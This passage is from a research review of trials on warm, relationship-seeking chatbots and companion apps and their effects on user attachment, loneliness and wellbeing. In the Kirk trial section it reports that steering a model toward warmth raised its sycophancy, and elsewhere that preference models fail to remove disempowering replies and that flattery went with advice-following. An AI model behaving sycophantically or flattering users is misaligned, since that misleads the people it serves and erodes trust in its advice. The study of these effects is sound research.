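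The test is also narrower than reinforcement learning, which can produce new kinds of reply. The prompts were synthetic, and the researchers chose them for their difficulty.

The model that judged the replies was also inconsistent. It sometimes gave different verdicts on replies with no apparent difference, or on replies with identical advice because one added a phrase like "but you know best". Sharma and colleagues think the true effect may therefore be smaller than they measured. Random errors make good and bad replies look more alike, so they could also have hidden a real preference in either direction. If the flat result is right, a developer who wants fewer disempowering replies can't rely on a standard preference model to remove them and would have to train against them specifically.

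## A four-week trial that varied warmth by dose

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, several things about ChatGPT changed at once and nobody had measured users' wellbeing beforehand, so we can't tell from users' grief whether the old model had done them good. In 2025, Kirk and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a more controlled test. They made five versions of one model that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user, randomly assigned them to British adults, and measured liking, attachment and wellbeing over four weeks.

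### Setting the dose

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer represents every word, or part of a word, as a long list of numbers called activations, and passes them on to the next layer. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to the activations while the model runs. If *h* stands for the activations, *v* for the vector and λ for a multiplier, the next layer receives

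h + λv

Suppose the lists had only three numbers, with h = (2, −1, 0.5) and v = (0.4, 0.2, −0.6). A multiplier of 1 gives (2.4, −0.8, −0.1), a multiplier of 0.5 gives (2.2, −0.9, 0.2), and a multiplier of −1 pushes the activations the opposite way, to (1.6, −1.2, 1.1). The multiplier works like the dose of a drug, except that it can be negative.

The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta whose internal activations anyone can change. To find the right vector, they had language models write thousands of conversations with two possible replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. Training left Llama itself alone and adjusted only the numbers in *v*, until adding the vector made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and subtracting it made the other one more likely. For one pair of replies, the quantity that training tries to lower when it adds the vector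 is

loss = −log σ(0.1 × [log(s′/s) − log(a′/a)])

Here *s* and *a* are the original model's probabilities of writing the seeking and avoiding replies, and *s′* and *a′* are the probabilities with the vector added. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns score gaps into probabilities in the Bradley-Terry model. The loss is 0.693 for a vector with no effect and 0.626 for one that doubles the probability of the seeking reply and halves that of the avoiding reply.

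The trial used multipliers of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, with 0 being the ordinary Llama. Positive multipliers made the model more relationship-seeking, which goes further than a friendly tone, and negative ones made it colder and more formal.

The trial used steering instead of simpler written instructions because users can talk a chatbot out of following instructions. The researchers tested this with simulated users who asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, for instance by telling the model to act more like a tool. On a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, models following written instructions moved by about four points, while Llama steered at ±1.5 moved by less than a quarter of a point. Unsteered Llama also changed style easily, so the main analysis leaves out the zero dose and compares the two positive doses with the two negative ones.

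*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) finds that steering works on average, but that its effect varies from one prompt to the next and is unreliable for many behaviours. To check their vector, Kirk's team had 297 people rate how sociable, warm and human-like the model seemed, and the ratings rose with the multiplier. The model's coherence changed little, and at multipliers between −1 and 1 its scores on most standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding stayed within 2 to 5% of the ordinary Llama's.

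The model's score on sycophancy tests rose with the warmth multiplier, from 36.9% at −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. The trial used a narrower range of multipliers, so its versions differed less in sycophancy, but people given a warmer version still got a more sycophantic one. Any effect of the dose could therefore come from either the warmth or the sycophancy.

### Twenty short conversations

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and matched them to the UK census on age, gender and race. Of the 2,028 people who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 reached the last session. About 400 people used each version. They talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday, or at most three hours and 20 minutes over the four weeks. Users of the companion app Talkie, who spend more than 70 minutes a day on it, would reach that total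 in less than three days.

The trial also assigned conversation topics at random. Half the participants discussed personal matters such as health, work and relationships, and the other half debated UK policy with the model, which argued in favour of a proposal. In a separate random assignment, half the participants used a version of the model that remembered earlier conversations. People noticed the memory, but it made no difference to how much they liked the model or to their wellbeing.

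Another 1,506 people from the same pool had one session and filled in a follow-up survey after a month without the model. Kirk and colleagues did not assign people to the two studies at random. Someone willing to do a task every weekday for a month may differ from someone who signs up for one session, so comparisons between the studies are weaker evidence than comparisons within them.

Participants earned £12 an hour, plus bonuses for completing weeks. The pay helps explain why so few left, but it also means their daily return can't be taken as a sign that they wanted to come back, so the researchers had to ask them.

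| Outcome, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Average difference, relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| How likeable the model was | +7.4 |
| How engaging it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Relying on it | +2.7 |
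| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |

### Liking that faded

After the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points a session as people tired of the warmth. Ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19, which accounts for slightly more than half of the change.

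A steady decline from 11 points to 4 would average 7.5 over the month, but the paper reports an average of 5.4 for engagingness. The downward trend is clear, though the early lead may have been somewhat smaller than 11.

If the gap kept closing at the same speed, it would disappear after another 11 or 12 sessions, but nobody knows whether it would keep closing that fast. People usually get used to things quickly at first and more slowly later. If that happened here, the warm versions could keep a small lead indefinitely.

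Emotional conversations followed a similar course. After the first session, people rated them 2.7 points more engaging than the political ones, but the average difference over the month was not significant. People also rated the emotional conversations 4.3 points less helpful.

Liking peaked at the moderately relationship-seeking version, with a multiplier of 0.5, and fell at 1. Because the trial tested only five doses, the true peak could be at 0.4 or 0.6 instead. The researchers compare the drop to the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at robots that look almost human. A model that claims to have lived through something may put people off because they know it hasn't. Garbled answers are a less likely explanation, given the coherence ratings in the earlier check.

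Unlike the other two ratings, helpfulness was no higher for the warm versions, either at the start or later. The margin of error rules out a difference of more than about 2.3 points. Participants could evidently enjoy a conversation more without finding it more helpful.

### Wanting that grew

The main measure of wanting was a single statement that participants rated every Friday: "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Kirk and colleagues call this separation distress. It was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It rose in every group, by an average of 1.9 points a week, and rose faster at higher doses. Over the same weeks, participants felt less and less understood by the model.

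Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the model for good, along with a paid daily task that 93% said they had enjoyed. Losing the task could explain part of the increase across all groups, but it can't easily explain why the warm versions led to more sadness than the cold ones, since everyone's pay ended at the same time.

A rating of mild sadness also falls well short of what psychologists mean by attachment. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies of bonds with robots and chatbots, which found that the studies did not establish true attachment or a behavioural addiction. Under classic attachment theory, a person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them when distressed, draws enough security from them to explore the world, and is distressed when separated. The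 trial's Friday question covers only distress at separation, although the trial's questions about reliance touch on turning to someone when distressed.

At the end of the trial, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the model or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. 44% chose to say goodbye, and their average separation distress was 66, compared with 36 among those who finished immediately. Some former users of GPT-4o had wanted the same opportunity. Lai quotes one who addressed a chatbot called Hugh and wrote, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye".

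On average, relationship-seeking made no significant difference to the goodbye rate. The rate was highest for the moderately warm version, but it was also raised at the coldest setting, so the two effects cancelled out when warm versions were compared with cold ones. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative towards the model afterwards, against 2 to 3.5% at the other doses, perhaps because they had hoped for a warmer reply. A goodbye may express attachment, politeness or curiosity, so the goodbye rate is an ambiguous measure of attachment, and the average result doesn't support the idea that warmth creates it.

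The odds that someone said goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session. If 44% of people said goodbye after a month, about 28% did after one session, so much of this behaviour occurs without long acquaintance. This is one of the comparisons between the two studies that selection could distort.

Participants also rated how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future. A month with a relationship-seeking version raised this rating by 5.8 points relative to a relationship-avoiding one, after adjusting for their answers at the start. A month of emotional conversations raised it by 7.5 points relative to political ones. After a single session, neither difference was significant a month later. These ratings measure only intentions, and nobody has reported whether the participants went on to use companion apps.

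Some of the largest effects were on what people thought the model was. People who used relationship-seeking versions rated it 14.5 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, though most still saw it as a tool. After a month, but not after a single session, they also gave 4.9-point higher ratings on whether AI systems in general are conscious and have feelings. None of the wellbeing questionnaires would detect this change. It could still matter on theories that count knowledge as part of a good life, because the model's claims to have feelings came from a vector the researchers had added and were not evidence about consciousness.

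### Four profiles and the number needed to harm

Participants' average wanting of the model can rise while their average liking of it falls, even if no one person shows both changes. The researchers therefore fitted two lines for each participant, one through the daily ratings of likeability and engagingness and one through the weekly ratings of separation distress, and sorted people by whether each line sloped up or down.

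| Liking | Wanting | Name of the profile | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Aligned engagement | 45.2% |
| Down | Up | Decoupled dependency | 23.0% |
| Down | Down | Aligned disengagement | 18.1% |
| Up | Down | Decoupled satiation | 13.8% |

The largest group grew fonder of the model in both senses. The 23% in the dependency profile show the pattern that Robinson and Berridge describe in addiction. Kirk's team then asked whether warmth made this profile more common, and expressed the answer as a number needed to harm. This is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one more of them to be affected:

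number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking (warm) version instead of a relationship-avoiding (cold) one, one more would show the profile, or about 43 more per 1,000. Combined with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies rates of roughly 25% with warm versions and 21% with cold ones. The figure is also one in 23 for emotional topics compared with political ones.

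The number fell to 11 when the researchers compared people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version against people who discussed politics with a cold one. That is 91 extra people per 1,000, or about 27% against 18%. They describe this effect as considerably stronger, but it is about the sum of 43 for the warmth and 43 for the topic. The data show two small increases adding up, and give no reason to think that warmth is especially risky in emotional conversations.

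These tests were one-sided, so they looked only for an increase. This was legitimate because the researchers had predicted an increase in advance, but it makes the results look stronger than they are by the usual two-sided standard. For relationship-seeking, the one-sided p-value of 0.025 corresponds to 0.05 in a two-sided test, and the matching 95% range is roughly 0 to 87 extra people per 1,000. The evidence for the combined comparison is stronger, with a range of about 30 to 150.

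The word "harm" also overstates what was measured. The main classification uses only the direction of each line. Someone whose liking falls from 90 to 88 while her sadness rises from 5 to 8 fits the dependency profile, although she still likes the model a great deal and hardly minds losing it. Liking for the warm versions tended to fall, and sadness tended to rise for everyone, so some people would fit the profile through ordinary habituation. Problematic use, as Dolan describes it, involves losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out other parts of life or continuing despite real damage. Participants were paid to talk to a model for a set time each day, so they had little chance to show any of these.

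Liking can also fade in good relationships. The researchers point out that excitement wanes in long friendships and marriages while attachment deepens, and people still benefit from these relationships. Whether the pattern is worrying depends on how it affects wellbeing.

### No measurable effect of warmth on wellbeing

Participants completed the four wellbeing questionnaires before and after the month. The 23 questions overlapped heavily, so the researchers combined them into two scores. The emotional health score mainly reflects wellbeing, depression and anxiety, and the social health score mainly reflects loneliness and contact with family and friends.

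| Comparison, after four weeks | Emotional health | Social health |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding | 0.00 SD (−0.05 to 0.05) | 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10) |
| Emotional topics minus political topics | −0.06 SD (−0.11 to −0.01) | not reported as different |

The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals. Relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on the emotional or social health score. The interval for emotional health narrowly excludes an effect, in either direction, as large as that of giving up Facebook (0.060 SD). The interval for social health is consistent with a small benefit.

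The result applies only to the comparison between warm and cold versions. If wellbeing were highest at a multiplier of 0 and fell equally on both sides, the positive and negative doses would have the same average wellbeing, and this comparison would find no difference. Finding no average difference also doesn't rule out harm to a small minority of users.

The trial did find a small difference between topics. People who spent the month discussing their own lives ended with emotional health 0.06 SD lower than those who debated policy. The emotional conversations may not have hurt them, because the emotional group was no different from people who had only one session (0.01 SD), while the political group was 0.09 SD better off than those people. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that the emotional group missed a benefit they could have had from spending the time differently. But this reading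 relies on the non-random comparison between the two studies. Also, the interval printed beside the 0.09, from 0.08 to 0.25, isn't centred on it, so one of those numbers is probably wrong.

Another possible explanation is the order of the final session, in which participants answered the wellbeing questions after their usual conversation. Those who had just discussed a difficult relationship may have remembered the past two weeks as worse than those who had just discussed policy did. A survey sent a few days later would have avoided this.

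Warmth briefly improved people's mood. Right after a conversation, people who had talked to relationship-seeking versions felt 2.5 points more positive on a 100-point scale than those who had talked to relationship-avoiding ones. This difference shrank over the month and did not appear in the questionnaires. A developer who asked users how they felt at the end of a chat would therefore have recorded a benefit that four weeks of chats did not produce.

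The trial therefore found that people preferred warmth, but that it left their wellbeing unchanged. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on AISI's research, Gausen argues that training on short-term preferences may select features that damage users' wellbeing in the long run. That remains possible, but this trial did not find that warmth itself harmed people.

Kirk's team think the more likely harm is displacement, in which time with a chatbot replaces something better. Five to ten minutes a day displaces very little, so the trial was a weak test of this idea. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), regular ChatGPT users who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became less lonely and spent more time with other people, which gives the idea some support. But those users mostly wanted help with tasks,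 so the study provides little evidence about warmth.

### What a preference test would choose

Kirk and colleagues argue that developers overestimate how much people will like relationship-seeking later, because they collect preferences for training in single interactions, when it is most appealing. The trial did not train a model on its ratings, but they can be used to test this argument roughly.

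Suppose individual engagingness ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points (an invented but plausible figure). With a lead of 11 points, a randomly chosen user of a warm version would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen user of a cold one about 62% of the time. With a lead of 4 points, this falls to 54.5%. In the Bradley-Terry model, those percentages correspond to a warmth bonus of 0.50 after one session and 0.18 after twenty.

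A preference model trained on first-session ratings would thus reward warmth nearly three times as strongly as one trained on week-four ratings. Either model would make the chatbot warmer if nothing else in training opposed warmth, but the difference matters when another signal does. For example, if a warm answer lost 0.3 points for being less accurate, only the first-session bonus would outweigh the loss.

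Waiting would also change the preferred dose. Suppose liking, measured from its level at a multiplier of 0, follows these invented curves, which reproduce the leads of 11 and 4 points and have an average peak at 0.5:

session 1: 7.3λ − 5λ²

session 20: 2.7λ − 5λ²

The first curve peaks at 0.73 and the second at 0.27, so a developer free to pick any dose would choose a much cooler model in week four than in the first session. A developer limited to the trial's five versions would choose 0.5 both times, narrowly ahead of 1 in the first session and of 0 in the last. The researchers' curves also had a cubic term, which would make the shift smaller. Keeping the dose at 0.73 would lower liking by only about one point out of 100 by week four.

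Asking raters a different question could help more than waiting longer to ask. A developer who asked which version was more helpful would have found no preference for warmth in the first session or the last. Perceived helpfulness isn't wellbeing either, and people rated political debates as more helpful than emotional conversations, perhaps partly because the debates are easier to learn from. But asking about helpfulness would at least not have rewarded a trait that brought no measurable benefit.

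The warm and cold versions produced equal wellbeing scores, so those scores alone gave no basis for choosing between them. By that measure, the warm version did users no harm, and the pleasure of the conversations might even be a reason to prefer it. The case against it rests on other results, such as greater attachment to a product that the company can withdraw and greater demand for AI companionship. Someone who considers those harmless has little reason to object to the moderately warm version on the evidence of this trial.

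The researchers are optimistic about the cooler versions because people grew to like them. But participants who found a cold version dull on the first day came back because they were paid to, and by the twentieth session their ratings had risen by about 3.6 points. Ordinary users could have switched to a warmer competitor in the first week, so a company that released the cooler model might lose users who would have come to like it.

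Ratings of this model also may not fully apply to current ones. Llama-3.1-70B dates from 2024 and was much smaller than the best models even at the time of the trial. A more capable chatbot might use warmth more helpfully, by noticing what a particular person needs, or it might be harder to stop using.

### Where released models fall on the scale

To compare the trial's doses with real products, the researchers gave 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 by companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. GPT-4.1 scored each reply for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale. Scores rose by an average of 0.95 points a year (95% interval 0.69 to 1.20). The researchers scored the five steered versions of Llama in the same way so that they could convert a model's score into a multiplier.

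The median model from 2025 corresponded to a multiplier of 0.27, with an interval from 0.21 to 0.39. That is about halfway between the ordinary Llama and the version that participants liked best and became most attached to. Each model answered each prompt once, in its standard form, so the figure doesn't cover "friendly" settings or companion characters.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that training on short-term preferences may explain the rise. Other causes would also fit, such as companies copying one another's style or newer models learning from the text of older ones. On the dose curve, liking peaks near 0.5, so the trend should level off there if developers are following users' ratings. Models well beyond that point would suggest another cause. In the earlier check of the steering vector, one unit of the multiplier corresponded to about 2.4 points on a similar ten-point scale, so a rise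 of 0.95 points a year is roughly 0.4 units. At that rate, the median model would have reached 0.5 during 2026. Repeating the survey with this year's models could show whether the rise stopped there.

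## What outcome studies of companion chatbots found

Kirk and colleagues' main trial compared a warm chatbot with a cold one, so it cannot show whether people who talk to a companion chatbot end up better off than they would without one. Researchers who have studied this disagree, and much of the disagreement comes from how soon they asked people how they felt and what they compared the chatbot with.

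### Relief after fifteen minutes

The best-known evidence of benefit comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), a working paper later published in the *Journal of Consumer Research*. In one experiment, people answered a three-item version of the UCLA loneliness scale before and after spending 15 minutes on one activity. Higher scores mean more loneliness.

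| Activity | People analysed | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Talking to a stranger online | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The groups were too small to confirm the researchers' conclusion that the chatbot worked about as well as a human stranger and better than YouTube. The chatbot's lead over YouTube was 3.7 points with a standard error of about 2.4, so it could be due to chance. The difference between the chatbot and the stranger was close to zero, but its standard error was about 3.4 points, so the stranger could have been noticeably better or worse. The chatbot did clearly better than doing nothing, but this is a weak test because sitting alone without a phone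 made people lonelier.

A later experiment with 1,381 people tested which qualities of the chatbot mattered. Everyone talked to GPT-4, but the model was given different instructions for different groups. A caring companion lowered loneliness by 8.7 points, while a formal assistant that offered no emotional responses lowered it by 2.1. A version limited to converting units, doing sums and correcting grammar made no significant difference. People also felt more "heard" by the companion than by the assistant (71 against 25 out of 100).

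This is good evidence that a warm chatbot can relieve loneliness for a while. It is less clear how much of the relief came from warmth, because the researchers also told the assistant to be concise and stick to tasks, so lonely people who wanted to chat got less conversation. In Kirk's trial, by contrast, the cold versions discussed the same topics as the warm ones.

De Freitas and colleagues also ran a one-week study in which 314 people talked for 15 minutes a day to a companion that remembered earlier conversations, while 362 others just answered the loneliness questions once a day. The chatbot users' loneliness averaged 36.6 before the conversations and 30.7 after them, and it dropped every day. After their chats they were less lonely than the control group, and the difference was statistically significant on four of the seven days.

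But the control group, who only filled in a short survey, also became less lonely, by 1.4 points a day. The chatbot users' lead over them did not grow during the week. There is also no sign that the chatbot users were less lonely than the control group before their next conversation. They averaged 36.6 before the chats, while the control group averaged 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 on days 2, 3 and 5. The relief seems to have worn off by the following day. Someone who feels lonely every evening might still welcome it, but the study doesn't show that a week of companionship made people less lonely in general.

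Texting with another person may reduce loneliness more than texting with a chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which people texted either an AI companion or a randomly chosen peer every day, and loneliness fell more among those who texted a peer. The comparison wasn't quite fair, since the paired peers had met briefly in person and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. A peer can also introduce someone to other people, which no chatbot in these studies could do.

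### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In a longer trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT over four weeks, or about 11 per person per day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and one of three conversation types (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

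An early version of the paper reported some advantages for voice. In the later version, neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes.

The engaging voice is the closest thing in this trial to extra warmth. With about 327 people per mode, a simple comparison of two modes has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 SD, which is nearly four times the effect of giving up Facebook. Adjusting for starting scores would make smaller differences detectable. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large effect, but only weak evidence against a small one. It also had no group without a chatbot.

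People who chose to use ChatGPT more, whichever version they had, ended the month with worse outcomes. It is tempting to conclude that heavy use harmed them, but an invented example shows why the data can't establish that. Suppose 100 people join a trial and the chatbot has no effect on anyone. Halfway through, 50 of them have a bad stretch, perhaps because a partner moves out, and their loneliness score settles at 60. The other 50 stay at 40. Of the people having a bad time, 30 start using the chatbot heavily, compared with 10 of the others. The averages are then

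heavy users: (30 × 60 + 10 × 40) / 40 = 55

light users: (20 × 60 + 40 × 40) / 60 = 46.7

Heavy users end up eight points lonelier, even though the chatbot had no effect. Adjusting for loneliness at the start wouldn't remove this difference, because everyone started equally lonely. If the researchers had picked the heavy users at random, both groups' loneliness scores would have averaged about 50.

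An accompanying analysis covered more than three million ChatGPT conversations and a survey of over 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges, and very heavy users reported more dependence. A trial of ordinary users can easily miss effects on such a small group. If 1% of ChatGPT users use it mainly for emotional support, a random sample of 981 would include about ten of them.

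### Advice that people took

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues had 2,302 British adults talk with GPT-4o once for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. GPT-4o gave the hobby group advice too, and 59.5% of them said they had followed it.

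People followed serious advice about as readily as trivial advice. Among those who called their problem very severe, 62% followed the advice they got. An exploratory analysis found that people were more likely to follow advice from conversations in which the model flattered them more. The researchers didn't vary flattery, so people who invite compliments may just be more willing to act on advice.

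Talking about a problem lowered wellbeing slightly compared with talking about hobbies (by 0.09 on the researchers' combined score), but only immediately after the conversation. By the follow-up, the difference was 0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04. Giving the model personal details about the user raised wellbeing at follow-up by 0.05, but people who got personalised advice still did no better than the hobby group.

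Participants who followed the advice rated how much better it had made them feel about one point higher, on a five-point scale, than those who didn't. The difference was the same in the hobby group as among the people with problems, so these ratings don't prove that the advice was good. People who are ready to change something in their lives may both take advice and feel better afterwards, whoever gives it.

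The control group also helps prevent the opposite mistake of blaming conversations about personal problems for any harm that follows. In each condition, roughly 6–8% of people got measurably worse on short depression or anxiety questionnaires and crossed the threshold for a likely disorder. The rate was about the same whether people had discussed a personal problem or their hobbies. Without that comparison, it would look alarming that some 120 to 160 of the about 2,000 people who discussed a personal problem with a chatbot deteriorated within weeks.

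Luettgau and colleagues used a filter to remove harmful replies, though only 0.09% of the model's messages were potentially harmful. Participants also had just one conversation, which is very different from relying on a companion for months. The trial still shows that a chatbot can considerably influence what people do without any lasting effect on how they feel.

### A year on Character.AI

People who already use companion apps are harder to study, because researchers can't randomly assign them their habits. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also shared their chat histories. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026.

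Only 11.8% of respondents gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, although 51% described their chatbot with words like "friend" or "romantic partner". Those who used it mainly for companionship scored 0.48 points lower on wellbeing than people who used it as intensively for other reasons. This is about the same as the 0.47-point gap between single people and people in relationships.

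The study is often summed up as showing that intense companionship is bad for people, and the numbers are more interesting than that. Among people with other main reasons, more intense use went with *higher* wellbeing, by 0.30 points for each standard deviation. For companionship users, the model adds −0.31 to this:

0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01

Heavy companionship users therefore felt about the same as light ones. The gap between companionship users and other users widens with intensity because the other users seem to feel better as intensity rises. This may be partly because the intensity scale includes questions about how attached people feel to their chatbots as well as how long they spend with them.

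For self-disclosure, the corresponding sum is 0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30, so companionship users who were more willing to confide in their chatbots did report lower wellbeing. But this may be because people in trouble have more to confide. Of the conversations with a lot of disclosure, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts. Both patterns also rest on only about 133 people, and neither was significant when the researchers instead identified companionship from users' descriptions of their chatbots.

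A follow-up could in principle show which came first. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of the 331 who were still using chatbots, 217 described their relationship with the chatbot as companionship, up from 173.

How intensively people had used chatbots at the start had no direct link with their wellbeing a year later. What went with lower wellbeing was being heavily engaged at the end. Those users also spent less time with other people in person, which the researchers interpret as displacement. They estimate its size by multiplying two links, from chatbot use to time with people and from time with people to wellbeing:

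−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02 SD

By the paper's estimates, reduced contact with people accounts for a little over a quarter of the association with low wellbeing, although the abstract describes it as the main explanation. The remaining −0.06 SD is larger, though not statistically significant.

A bigger problem is that the chatbot use, the time with people and the wellbeing in this calculation all come from the same final survey. People who moved to a new city in the tenth month might see fewer friends, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more, which could produce the same correlations. The study also lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they had left the recruitment website. Those who came back had started with lower wellbeing and less intense use than those who didn't. The researchers corrected for the differences they had measured but could not correct for any others.

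### Chatbots designed to improve mental health

*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of companion apps and therapy chatbots, finds more randomised trials and stronger evidence for therapy chatbots. These deliver specific content, such as exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, whereas companion apps mostly offer open-ended conversation.

Researchers at Dartmouth College built Therabot, a chatbot that provides therapy. In a trial they published in 2025, 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders either used it for four weeks or went on a waiting list. Among those with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51% in Therabot users, much more than among those on the waiting list. The participants started out unwell, so they had more room to improve than the volunteers in the trials of ordinary chatbots. People on a waiting list also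 get no attention and know they are missing out, which tends to make the treatment look more effective than it is.

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week randomised student trial of Flourish, the wellness app that never pressed users to stay in De Freitas's study of farewells. Students given the app used it on three and a half days a week, although the study required only two. Their loneliness and sense of belonging improved slightly compared with the control group, but their negative feelings did not. The trial suggests that an app can be pleasant enough for people to use more than they have to and still benefit them slightly.

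### Attachment, dependence or addiction

Some researchers describe heavy companion use as an addiction. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people who escape into role-play, people who treat the chatbot as a companion, and people who go down "epistemic rabbit holes". *People are not becoming "AIholic"* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) questions whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a sound concept.

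The *Addictive Behaviors Reports* review of 12 studies that Dolan reported on questions whether people's bonds with companions amount to either addiction or attachment. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* argues that they do amount to attachment, partly because users turn to companions for relief and comfort, as people do with those they are attached to. But comfort is only one of the four marks of attachment in the classic theory, and people also get it from things they are not attached to, such as a hot bath. It would be stronger evidence of attachment if a companion made people confident enough to go out and do things without it.

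The questionnaires are part of the problem. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, researchers often adapt scales for social media or smartphone addiction, or write their own, and some of these may confuse emotional dependence with practical dependence. For example, a programmer with a deadline during an outage would agree with the statement "I feel uneasy when I can't use it", as would someone who can't sleep until her companion chatbot has said goodnight. Another review, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, mentions a feeling of "incompleteness" when people can't reach an AI system. Researchers have interpreted this as a sign of a deeper bond, but it could equally be what people feel when they leave their phone at home.

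The distress may still be real. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, lists emotional dependency among the risks of companion chatbots but notes that the evidence doesn't establish it as a clinical disorder. Lakhan (2026), in *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, suggests a stricter test that requires both repeated difficulty in adjusting one's use and lasting, clinically significant distress or trouble functioning. A man who keeps missing work because he was up talking to his companion might meet this test, but one who chats to it every evening, sleeps well and sees his friends would not, however much he would miss it.

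That test is more useful to a developer than the word "addiction" because it focuses on sleep, work and friendships, which a company could ask users about. It doesn't focus on affection for the chatbot, which by itself is weak evidence of harm.

### Average, isolated and heavy users

Side by side, the studies that followed people for a week or more look like this:

| Study | Length | What the researchers compared | Result |
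|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 1 week | Daily companion chats with daily questions only | Less lonely just after each chat, with no sign of a lasting gain |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2–3 weeks after one chat | Personal advice with talk about hobbies | No difference in wellbeing |
| MIT Media Lab and OpenAI | 4 weeks | Text and two voices, three kinds of conversation | No significant differences |
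| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Relationship-seeking with relationship-avoiding versions | No detectable difference in wellbeing |
| *AI for Proactive Mental Health* | 6 weeks | A wellness app with a control group | Small gains in loneliness and belonging |
| Zhang and colleagues | About 1 year | More and less engaged users, not randomly assigned | Lower wellbeing among users still heavily engaged |

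A warm chatbot makes the average user feel better for a few minutes, but the randomised trials have not found that its manner makes a difference weeks later. It is less clear whether using a chatbot at all makes a difference. Three of the trials in the table compared one kind of chatbot conversation with another. Those that compared use with non-use had conflicting results. Students benefited slightly from using Flourish, while ChatGPT users who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became less lonely. The apps and users were very different, and none of these trials gave people a commercial companion for several months.

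The evidence on isolated users conflicts. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which companion use was associated with higher wellbeing, most strongly among very lonely people. Zhang and colleagues found no sign that chatbot companionship made up for having few friends and relatives to confide in. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because one study measured how lonely people felt and the other how many confidants they had, and a person with a large family can still be very lonely.

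Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* goes further and links intense use by people with small networks to poor wellbeing, but the paper's estimates suggest the reverse. A one-standard-deviation rise in intensity went with 0.36 points more wellbeing for people whose networks were one standard deviation smaller than average, and 0.14 points more for people whose networks were one standard deviation larger. People with few confidants felt worse overall, but among them, intensive users felt better than light users. Again, this may only mean that people who are coping well are more enthusiastic about their hobbies, including chatbots.

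Support from a chatbot might also help and harm the same person. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times over a short period. Feeling supported by a chatbot at the second survey predicted less loneliness at the third. But it also predicted more anxiety about dealing with people, which in turn predicted more loneliness later. The study was observational, so it doesn't establish that chatbot support caused either effect.

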